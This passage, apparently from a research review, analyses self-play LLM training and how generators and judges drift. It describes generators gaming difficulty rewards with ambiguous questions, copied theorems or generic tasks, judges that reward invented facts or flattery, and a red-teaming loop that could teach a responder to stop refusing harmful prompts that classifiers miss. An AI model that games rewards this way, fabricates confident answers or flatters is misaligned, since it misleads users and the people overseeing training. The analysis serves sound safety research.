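R-Zero measures a question's difficulty by how often the responder's answers agree, and the generator gets its full reward of 1 when they split evenly. An ambiguous question can produce that split without being hard. Suppose a maths question has two readings, one giving 12 and the other 18, and the responder solves both without error but picks each reading half the time. The generator gets the full reward, while a clear question that the responder solves just as reliably earns 0. To keep earning the full reward with clear questions, the generator has to find harder ones as the responder improves. Ambiguous questions are easier to write, and the responder can get much better at maths without its answers to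 them agreeing any more often.

The disagreement can also disappear because R-Zero trains the responder to match the most common answer. The responder may learn to pick the same reading of an ambiguous question every time without learning any maths, and the generator then needs a new ambiguity to produce disagreement.

An answer key doesn't solve the problem. If the key lists 12 as correct, half the answers pass, which maximizes both the variance and eva's best-minus-worst gap.

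### What happened to R-Zero's questions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured this drift by running R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and sampling 200 questions from each round. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, to judge whether each question was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's agreement filter, which in this version keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the answers agree, made this worse. Only 27.64% of the questions it kept in round five were valid, and an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. A question with two readings gets about 50% agreement, so it passes. The upper limit removes questions that the responder answers consistently, which are more often valid.

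Among 1,317 invalid questions from the responder's training sets, 29% contradicted themselves, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous in the strict sense, and 14% lacked necessary information. Most of the rest were badly formed. A responder that tries to answer any of these has to make something up, and may make up something different on each attempt.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set. In the other set, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two runs began similarly, but the model trained on the repaired set finished with an average of 49.9% on seven maths tests, compared with 46.5% for the other, which was barely above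 the untrained model's 46.2%.

This is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline. But repairing a question also gives the responder a correct answer to match, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better questions from that of better labels. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would have shown whether the invalid ones harmed training or just didn't help. The problem is probably larger in the real loop, where 72% of the questions that passed the filter in round five were invalid, compared with 40% of the unrepaired set.

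### Teaching the responder to reject bad questions

The remedy in *Questioning the Questions* is a method called R-Quest, which trains the responder to recognize invalid questions before self-play starts:

1. GPT-5.6-Sol labels questions from earlier R-Zero runs as valid or invalid and solves the valid ones. This gives 1,943 training examples.
2. The responder trains on them briefly. It earns 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and gets 0 for other mistakes.
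3. During self-play, the responder checks each new question nine times. If more than half of the checks reject it, the generator gets a negative reward and the question stays out of training.
4. Questions that pass earn the usual reward for splitting the answers, provided they also pass a check for repetition.

Labelled examples make up a tenth of the responder's training data in every later round, so that it doesn't forget how to reject questions. The results after ten rounds were very different from R-Zero's:

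| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that are valid | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Majority answers that are correct, on valid questions | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Average on seven maths tests | 34.6% | 51.9% |

R-Zero ended almost 12 points below the untrained model. The share of its questions that were valid had partly recovered since round five, but by then the majority answers it used as labels were nearly always wrong even on valid questions, so the responder was still learning from false labels.

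The validity check mattered more than the repetition check. The responder's score declined mildly without the repetition check but stayed above the starting point, whereas it collapsed in the late rounds without the validity check.

R-Quest depends heavily on GPT-5.6-Sol, though only before self-play begins. That model supplied the labels and reference answers that R-Quest keeps replaying, and R-Zero received neither. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the validity of the final questions, so the high valid share partly measures how well R-Quest learned that model's standards. The responder's validity check probably also discards some good questions. On 297 held-out questions, the round-ten responder caught 86% of the invalid ones but rejected about 40% of the valid ones, judging by its published accuracy.

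### Generic tasks and SCOPE's quality gates

An open-ended task can be clear but useless. Suppose SCOPE's generator receives an article about one bridge but writes a prompt for a discussion of infrastructure in general. A sensible essay might meet two rubric criteria about economic effects and miss two that require the bridge's cost and opening date. The average score is 0.5, so the generator gets the maximum difficulty reward even though the task gives the responder no reason to look up the bridge.

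SCOPE's two quality gates, one for clear naming and one for relevance to the article, are meant to stop this. Kwan and colleagues removed both gates in an experiment with Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Average on eight open-ended tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.7 |
| Three rounds without gates | 37.4 |
| Three rounds with gates | 43.1 |

Without the gates, the generator drifted toward a narrow range of generic tasks that ignored the article but still led to middling rubric scores. The versions with and without gates performed similarly through round two, so a shorter experiment would not have revealed the damage. With the gates, the model kept improving in a longer run, reaching 44.8 after six rounds, although each round added less than the one before.

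The experiment used one model and removed both gates together, so it doesn't separate their effects. A frozen copy of the starting model applies both gates, which shows that a check needn't come from a stronger model. Comparing a task with an article may, however, be easier than deciding whether a maths question has a solution.

The gates check only a task's subject and whether a reader can identify the people, places or things in it, so a task that passes may still be impossible to answer. Kwan and colleagues warn that the gates don't explicitly screen for harmful content, which could spread from one round to the next.

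### Valid theorems that teach nothing

Generators can drift even when grading is exact. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. A Lean statement has only one reading, and a checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so the program doesn't make the kind of grading errors a reward model makes. But a theorem with contradictory assumptions can still pass, because anything follows from a contradiction.

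The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems. For each unsolved target, the generator writes a related but simpler theorem, and the responder makes eight attempts to prove it. If a share *s* of the attempts succeeds, the generator receives a reward of 1 − *s*. It receives no reward for theorems with no successful attempts or for the easiest 30% of each batch.

With this reward alone, the generator eventually produced long, convoluted statements. The share of theorems whose conclusions contained "or" rose from under 10% to over 80%, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the target set. The responder had more provable theorems to train on than it did under the full method, but it solved fewer of the targets.

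To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues add a third role, the Guide, played by another copy of the starting model that isn't trained during self-play. The Guide scores each new theorem on how relevant it is to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The generator's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score, so the generator gets little reward for a messy theorem, however hard it is. With the Guide, the share of theorems containing "or" stayed close to that of the target set.

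Curves fitted to the results predict that the full method would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. This gain is modest, though it exceeds the 1.1 points below which Bailey and colleagues are cautious about differences. Showing the generator an unsolved target mattered more. Without the Guide, self-play clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the target theorems when the generator saw targets, but did no better when it didn't.

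The Guide also depends on human judgement. After a long trial run, the researchers examined the theorems it produced and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found. They also expect a frozen Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the responder improves.

*CasePlay* (2026), which trains models on medical case reports, starts from a similar observation, that questions of equal difficulty can require very different reasoning. It adds a quality score to the generator's reward, but the responder gives that score, so the responder's medical misconceptions may distort it.

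### Rewarding tasks that move the model in a useful direction

*CompassPlay* tries to measure usefulness more directly, by estimating whether training on a task would also help with a set of reference problems.

The calculation uses gradients. A task's gradient *g* is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise its loss on that task fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient for the reference problems, a small training step of size η on the task changes the reference loss as follows:

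$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$$

The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$r_{\text{generator}} = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Imagine a model with only two parameters, a reference gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 0.01. The responder solves each of these four tasks half the time, so a reward for difficulty would treat them all alike:

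| Task | Gradient | $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ | Change in reference loss | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 7 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| B | (8, 0) | 24 | −0.24 | 0.60 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, −1) | −7 | +0.07 | −0.99 |

Training on A helps with the reference problems, training on C makes no difference and training on D hurts. B has the largest predicted improvement, but only because its gradient is long. The cosine ignores length, so the generator can't raise its reward by writing tasks with large gradients that point partly the wrong way. With one run of each, rewarding the cosine gave 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on maths, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the dot product.

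The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both generator and responder. The tasks were Python exercises whose answers a program could check, and the reference set was 32 maths problems with correct solutions, which the generator never saw. Only tasks that the responder solved in some but not all attempts could earn the new reward.

| | Generator role not trained | Reward for difficulty | CompassPlay |
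|---|---|---|---|
| Average on three coding tests | 55.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Average on five maths tests | 48.0% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Processor-hours for 200 steps | 70 | 71 | 95 |

The two trained versions were each run three times. The coding lead is large compared with the variation between runs. The maths lead is less certain, because CompassPlay's three maths averages had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The paper calls maths "out-of-domain" because the training tasks were all coding, but the reward favoured tasks that helped with maths problems, so it was designed to improve maths.

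CompassPlay also took a third more computation. When both methods had used about 69 processor-hours, it led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths. It still needs far less computation than training a copy of the responder on each group of tasks and measuring the improvement. The paper's version of that approach, which follows an earlier method called SOAR, took 109 processor-hours for just 20 steps.

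A second experiment, which used Lean and the same 3,323 targets as Bailey and colleagues, shows how easily this kind of reward can go wrong. The generator saw a theorem that the responder had already proved and wrote a new one from it. The old theorem's proof supplied the reference gradient. A copy of the old theorem would match that gradient perfectly, so the generator learned to copy. By step 75 of training, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies, and an earlier check found that most were the same theorem with different names.

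Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the seed reduced copying to below 0.5%. The responder then needed 2,787 processor-hours to solve as many targets as it had after a full run of 4,652 processor-hours with the difficulty reward, a 40% reduction. The benefit was mainly speed, since the totals were close by the end of training, at 2,031 and 2,010 targets. Each method ran only once.

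### What the anchors bring in and what they miss

Most of these remedies tie the generator to an anchor, something outside its difficulty reward that limits what it can write. Each anchor brings in different information:

| Anchor | Outside information | Drift it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Seed or target prompts | Subjects and purposes that people chose | Rewrites that add impossible demands or change the meaning |
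| Old data mixed into training | Human prompts, if people wrote the old data | Any fault in the new prompts |
| Faithfulness check | The seed, its label and a judge's reading of both | Faithful rewrites that are too easy, or that come from a poor seed |
| Validity check | A program's results or a stronger model's labels | Valid prompts that teach nothing |
| KL penalty | The reference model's idea of a likely prompt | Fluent prompts that are vague or have no answer |
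| Source documents | Facts and topics from the text | Unanswerable or harmful tasks on the document's subject |
| Reference problems | Solved examples of the skill the developer wants | Neglect of skills that the examples don't cover |

Seeds work better when the developer chooses them to suit the responder. *D²Evo* (2026) shows its generator real problems that are moderately hard for the current responder, to discourage trivial and unsolvable questions. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) builds all its practice tasks around a single problem that the responder has to solve. But a seed can't guarantee a good rewrite, and eva trains on its rewrites without scoring them first.

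Mixing in old data dilutes bad prompts but doesn't remove them. Old prompts make up a fifth of eva's training set regardless of the quality of the rest. The source of the old data also matters. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* uses 1–5% of the available human data. *Test-Time Self-Play* mixes in earlier tasks from its own generator, which may help the responder remember them but adds no data from outside the training loop.

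Faithfulness checks like AdvGame's directly test whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of its seed prompt. They matter most in safety games, where a rewrite that turns a harmless seed into a harmful request would reverse the correct response. They don't measure whether the responder learns anything from a faithful rewrite.

A validity check works best when it decides whether the generator gets any reward. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the responder's failures count toward the generator's reward only if a verifier accepts the problem, so an invalid problem can't be rewarded as a hard one. The verifier for general maths is GPT-5.4, according to Li, Huang and colleagues.

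The check also has to be fairly strict. *Survive or Collapse* tested this on Python tasks. Its strict check admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, and looser versions also admitted a random fraction of the rejected programs. When 20% of the rejected programs were admitted, the responder's accuracy was 65%, close to the 67% it reached with the strict check. At 40%, accuracy fell below 1%. These thresholds are approximate, since admitting 5% partway through another run lowered accuracy from 69% to 48%. A language model that judges requests for advice would probably admit more bad prompts than a Python interpreter does.

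KL penalties are the weakest safeguard against invalid prompts, because an invalid question can be nearly as probable as a valid one. If 23.5% of the reference model's questions are invalid, the rate in R-Zero's first round, a generator could reach the 60.5% of round five with a KL term of only about 0.31. At β = 0.01, the value used in both *Questioning the Questions* and *Survive or Collapse*, the penalty is 0.003 points of reward, while a single well-placed ambiguity can raise the reward by up to 1. All the Python runs without a validity check collapsed despite the penalty. A much stronger penalty might prevent this, but it might also keep the generator from adapting to the responder's progress.

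Source documents help the judge as well as the generator. In *SPICE* (2025), the generator takes the correct answer from the text, so the loop doesn't need a majority vote to determine it. This suits questions with short answers. A request for advice or a poem has no answer to extract, so SCOPE needs rubrics and gates instead.

Reference problems come closest to showing what the developer wants the responder to learn. They would need some adaptation for ordinary preference training, because CompassPlay calculates gradients from verified solutions. A developer could use human-labelled preference pairs, but the gradient for each new prompt would still depend on which answer the judge chose as better.

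### Has anything worked without outside information?

The Python experiments in *Survive or Collapse* come closest to training without outside information. In one run, neither player's reward used the true output of the programs. The responder earned reward for agreeing with itself, and the generator's reward depended on how the responder's answers compared with the generator's own claimed answer. Accuracy still rose from 14% to 67%, as long as the interpreter filtered the programs. But the interpreter provides outside information, since it shows which programs have a definite output. The run also added few new tasks late in training, when fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the training pool.

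R-Quest without its validity check is a more direct test, because a frozen copy of the starting model made all the comparisons between questions. This version peaked above R-Zero and then collapsed. SCOPE improved for six rounds without help from a stronger model, but it used Wikipedia and a judge already trained on human data.

None of these methods has prevented drift over a long run without outside information. Preference training needs this information more, because no interpreter can verify that a request makes sense. But the amount of new human material can be small. CompassPlay's main experiment used just 32 solved problems, though it also used a program to check every task.

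## The judge that both players depend on

In ordinary preference training, the judge only scores the responder's answers. With an adaptive generator, the judge's scores also influence which prompts come next. In eva, the six rewards for a prompt's answers determine both how likely the prompt is to become a seed and which two answers form the preference pair. An error in those rewards trains the responder on the wrong preference and also brings it more prompts of the same kind.

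### Why adaptive prompts strain the judge

A reward model learns from comparisons of answers to a particular set of prompts, and it is most reliable on similar prompts. A fixed prompt set doesn't drift away from that training data, but a generator repeatedly rewrites its own prompts, and each pass can take them further from it.

In their mathematics for eva, Ye and colleagues assume that the reward model is always right, and in their experiments they keep it fixed. But they expect eva to produce prompts outside the reward model's training data, and say that the reward model would then need continual training. They list this mismatch as one possible reason why eva's gains shrink from round to round.

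Selection adds to the problem. A generator that favours prompts with high scores also favours prompts on which the judge's errors raise the score. Which errors do so depends on the generator's goal:

| Generator's goal | Judge error that earns it reward |
|---|---|
| High regret (eva) | Overrating one answer relative to the others |
| Low reward (Language Self-Play, J-Zero) | Underrating good answers |
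| Middling difficulty (SCOPE) | Grading that puts the average near one half, whatever the quality |
| Successful attack (Self-RedTeam) | Labelling a harmful prompt as harmless, so that a correct refusal counts as a mistake |

In Self-RedTeam, with both reward sizes set to 1, the generator gets −2 when the responder refuses a harmful prompt, but 0 if the classifier mistakes that prompt for a harmless one. If the misclassified prompt came from a harmless seed, the generator also earns the reward for a faithful rewrite. Training therefore favours harmful prompts that the classifier misses, and teaches the responder not to refuse them.

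### A scoring error that looks like regret

Random noise in the rewards can make a prompt look learnable, as with the request for a cat's name. A consistent error does more damage because it pushes the responder in the same direction every time.

Suppose the prompt is "When did the footbridge in my village open?" The responder can't know, and a good answer admits this and suggests where to look. The judge gives such an answer 0.45 and gives 0.85 to one that confidently invents a date. A careful person would give them 0.70 and 0.10. The table follows six answers to this prompt as training proceeds, with true regret measured from the honest answer's 0.70:

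| Answers that invent a date | Judge's average | Estimated regret (best − worst) | True average quality | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

At first the prompt looks very learnable, and DPO trains the responder to prefer the invented date. By the end, the estimated regret is zero, as it would be if the responder had mastered the prompt, but the true regret is at its highest. A judge that compares answers in pairs, like AdvGame's, would cause the same damage if it preferred the invented date.

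Sampling by regret also makes such prompts more common. Suppose 1% of the seeds trigger this error and have a gap of 0.40, while the rest have a gap of 0.10. In a fixed set used without selection, their share would stay at 1%. Sampling in proportion to the gap raises it to about 4%, and two more rounds would raise it to 14% and then 39% if every rewrite kept the flaw and the gaps stayed the same. The growth would be slower in eva, because some rewrites change the subject and a fifth of each training set consists of old prompts.

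### eva with stronger reward models

Ye and colleagues ran a round of eva with different reward models, two for DPO and two for SPPO:

| Algorithm | Reward model and its parameters | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ArmoRM, 8 billion | 60.1% | 55.4% | 8.90 |
| DPO | Skywork, 27 billion | 60.3% | 56.1% | 8.75 |
| SPPO | PairRM, 0.4 billion | 58.9% | 51.9% | 8.78 |
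| SPPO | PairRM, 8 billion | 60.2% | 52.7% | 8.89 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that eva's gains grow with the quality of the reward model. The larger reward model did better in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are small. Replacing a reward model with one 20 times its size added 1.3 points on Arena-Hard, which is within sampling error for a test of 500 prompts. They also say that the effect is clearer on AlpacaEval, possibly because of the data used to train these reward models. If so, part of the gain may come from the reward model and the test favouring the same kind of answer.

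A better reward model should improve training on fixed prompts too. To test whether adaptive prompts depend more on the judge, the researchers would have to train on fixed prompts with the same four reward models and compare the gains. A more direct test would be to have people compare pairs of answers to original prompts and to evolved prompts, then check how often the reward model agrees with them on each set. Ye and colleagues did neither, so their warning about evolved prompts is plausible but untested.

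### Self-RedTeam and the charge of overfitting

WildGuard both supplied Self-RedTeam's training rewards and graded several of its tests, so the responder might have learned to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues give three replies to this concern.

For the first, they trained Qwen2.5 7B again with rewards from Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier from a different developer, and kept the same tests:

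| Test | Original | Trained with WildGuard | Trained with Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| WildGuardTest disguised attacks | 30.3% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| HarmBench attacks | 27.8% | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks | 39.0% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 99.2% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
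| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4% | 34.9% | 33.8% |

Training with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard improved the WildGuard-graded results, which should have got worse if the safety gains came from learning WildGuard's quirks. Of the 11 safety measures, eight were better with Qwen3Guard, one was equal, and two were worse. Those two measure how often the responder answers harmless prompts, so Qwen3Guard may also have made it slightly more cautious.

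The second reply is that two judges that took no part in training recorded fewer successful automated attacks on every model tested. HarmBench's own classifier graded PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o graded X-Teaming. This is probably the best evidence that the responder became safer as measured by other judges.

The third reply relies on four test collections that have their own labels. Liu and colleagues say Self-RedTeam always improved on these, but the ordinary Llama model refused slightly fewer of the harmful prompts in one of them, StrongREJECT (95.8%, down from 97.1%). The labels also describe the prompts, not the model's answers. Liu and colleagues write that their safety tests run a harmfulness or refusal classifier on the first 512 tokens of each answer, so these tests may not be fully independent of classifiers either.

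Together, the replies make it unlikely that the gains are specific to WildGuard, but they don't rule out errors that several judges share. If WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o all fail to flag the same kind of harmful advice, swapping one for another won't reveal the problem. People with relevant expertise would need to read the answers, particularly those to attacks that all the judges classify as failed.

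### Writing the rubric and applying it

SCOPE's judge writes the rubrics and grades answers against them. Kwan and colleagues tested which job needs the stronger model. They started from Qwen3-8B after one round of SCOPE and trained the responder for one more round. They varied the size of either the rubric writer or the grader between 4 and 32 billion parameters and kept the other at 8 billion.

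Changing the grader barely affected the average on the eight open-ended tests, which stayed between 41.5 and 42.2. Using a 4-billion-parameter rubric writer lowered the average by 2.8 points, which is more than an ordinary second round of SCOPE adds. A 32-billion-parameter one raised it by only 0.5 points.

The rubrics suggest why. The smallest model often left out facts specific to the document and wrote criteria that any answer on the subject could meet. The larger models wrote criteria that required dates, sums of money and names. For an article about a bridge that cost £4 million, the criterion "gives the cost as £4 million" separates good answers from bad ones, and even a small grader can check it. The criterion "discusses the bridge's economic importance" may be true of all eight answers, which then get the same score and provide no training signal.

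The finding may not extend to rubrics that call for judgement, such as whether a story is moving. The experiment was also short, and a weak grader might do more harm in a longer one, where the responder has more time to learn its faults.

Kwan and colleagues saw this kind of delayed damage when they removed SCOPE's length penalty. The penalty multiplies the rubric score by a factor *L*, which is 1 for answers up to a soft limit and a small minimum, $\ell_{\min}$, beyond a hard limit. For an answer of length |*a*| between the two limits,

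$$L(a) = \ell_{\min} + \frac{1-\ell_{\min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{|a| - \ell_{\text{soft}}}{\ell_{\text{hard}} - \ell_{\text{soft}}}\right)\right)$$

An answer whose length is halfway between the limits keeps about half its score. The penalty offsets judges' tendency to give longer answers higher rubric scores.

Without it, Qwen3-8B did about as well as the full method through the second round. In the third round its average fell to 32.8, compared with 43.1 for the full method and 37.7 before training. The responder had learned to shorten its reasoning to leave more of its limited context for the visible answer, and training eventually collapsed.

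A fixed prompt set might not have prevented this, because the judge's bias concerned the answers rather than the prompts, but the generator may have made it worse. If padding raises the average rubric score, a generator that targets an average of one half has to write harder tasks, even though the responder hasn't become more capable.

### How J-Zero trains its judge

With a fixed judge, the responder can learn only the distinctions that the judge can make. J-Zero, published in August 2026, therefore trains the judge along with the two players. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with eight billion parameters.

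If the judge labelled its own training pairs, it would reinforce its own errors. Chu and colleagues instead label each pair by how the two answers came about. A round works as follows:

1. The generator trains for 5 steps and the responder for 15, with the judge fixed.
2. Both players answer tasks set aside for the judge's training. J-Zero marks the responder's answer as better, because the responder has practised answering while the generator has practised only making tasks hard.
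3. The generator also splits tasks into three to five subtasks. The responder solves each one, and the generator combines the results. J-Zero marks the combined answer as better than the responder's direct answer to the whole task.
4. The judge trains for 8 steps on equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Comparisons between the two players teach the judge to recognize answers below the responder's current level. The combined answers are meant to give the judge examples above that level, so that it can reward the responder for reaching it.

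The labels are often wrong. Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8, an outside language model, in both orders and left out ties. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the responder over the generator, but only 21.1% of those that favoured combined answers. With equal numbers of each, about 55% of the labels were right, barely better than chance. Agreement on combined answers passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%, while agreement on the other labels fell to about 66%. Chu and colleagues attribute the early failures to a responder that couldn't yet solve the subtasks reliably, and the later decline to tasks so hard that both players answer them badly.

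Even so, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. On "hard" pairs, in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. On "easy" pairs, in which the better answer is also the more elaborate one, it fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. Going by the published settings, the judge trained on only about 500 pairs per round, which may have limited the harm from the early mislabelled ones.

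### Did the learning judge help the responder?

Chu and colleagues compared several versions of J-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Judge | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| *No training at all* | *44.9* | *9.6* |
| 8 billion parameters, fixed | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion, learning only from responder against generator | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| 8 billion, learning only from combined answers | 53.7 | 19.6 |
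| 8 billion, learning from both | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion, fixed | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion, learning from both | 52.6 | 22.3 |

The fixed eight-billion-parameter judge accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Training the judge added 1.7 points on checkable tests and 4.4 on open-ended ones. The two versions scored similarly for three rounds, then the one with the fixed judge stopped improving. Chu and colleagues think the responder had reached the judge's limit.

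The results for the smaller judge don't fit this explanation well. With both judges fixed, the three-billion-parameter judge led to a better open-ended score than the larger one, 19.6 against 16.4, although a weaker judge should have imposed a lower limit if the judge's ability set it. The difference is more than two thirds of the gain from training the larger judge, so the choice of judge or chance differences between runs may account for some of the results.

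Retraining might also help because it changes the scores a little every round, so the responder has less time to learn any one fault in them. Rotating between several fixed judges would test this, because it would change the scores without improving any judge.

The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the one instruction-tuned model that Chu and colleagues tried. J-Zero raised the model's checkable average from 44.1 to 46.0 and its open-ended average from 17.0 to 17.3. There was no fixed-judge version for comparison. These small gains matter more than the larger ones on the other models because preference training usually starts from an instruction-tuned model.

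### Can three learners agree on a mistake?

A bias in the judge can still grow, because J-Zero's labels depend on the judge indirectly. Suppose the judge slightly overrates answers that begin by praising the question. The responder trains on the judge's scores and starts to praise questions. The generator isn't trained to answer, so it doesn't pick up the habit. When J-Zero compares their answers, it always marks the one with the praise as better, and the judge learns to score praise even higher. The next round repeats this with a stronger bias. Even if every label is correct because the responder's answers are better in other ways, the judge can still learn to reward the praise.

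Combined answers can introduce a different bias. An answer assembled from several parts is likely to be longer and have more headings, so the judge could learn to reward length and headings. The instruction for combining the parts discourages unnecessary length, but nothing in the loop checks whether it works.

The RM-Bench results are some evidence against this, since a judge that had come to favor elaborate answers should have done worse on the hard pairs. The responder also scored higher on open-ended tests graded by two outside language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4. But no people took part in these checks, and language models can share a bias toward the same style. RM-Bench is also a fixed test, so it can't measure the judge's accuracy on prompts the generator writes late in training.

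### A fixed judge or a learning one?

A fixed judge is easier to audit. Researchers can catalogue its faults once, compare scores from different rounds, and be sure the players haven't changed the standard. All three models trained with SCOPE improved in each of three rounds with a fixed judge, helped by source documents, quality gates and a length penalty. But the judge's faults also stay fixed, so the responder can learn to exploit them, and the developer has to find each one and write a rule against it.

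The judge may need to keep learning because the prompts and answers change, and a judge trained on older comparisons may no longer be able to rank them. J-Zero supports this, but it is only one method, and its gains from training the judge were modest. In safety training, fixed classifiers from several developers are the more cautious choice for now, because an error shared by both players and the judge could make harmful answers look safe.

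A developer could also retrain the judge on new human comparisons of answers to the generator's latest prompts. This would address the shift in prompts that Ye and colleagues warn about, and the labels wouldn't come from the players. But it would bring back some of the human work that self-play is meant to save.

Even a fixed judge needs regular human checks when the prompts adapt. In each round, human raters could choose the better of two answers to each of a random sample of current prompts, without seeing the judge's choice. About 290 pairs per round are enough to detect a fall in their agreement with the judge from 80% to 70% four times out of five. The raters should also check the prompts that earned the generator the most reward separately, because the judge's errors are probably concentrated there. If agreement falls, the developer can remove the affected prompts, correct the judge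 or stop training.

A learning judge needs the same checks and two more. One is a set of human comparisons kept out of training, to show whether the judge is moving away from people's preferences. The other is to check the automatic labels before the judge learns from them. In J-Zero's first round, people reading 100 of the pairs with combined answers would probably have found most of the labels wrong. The developer could then have left those pairs out until the responder was good enough at the subtasks.
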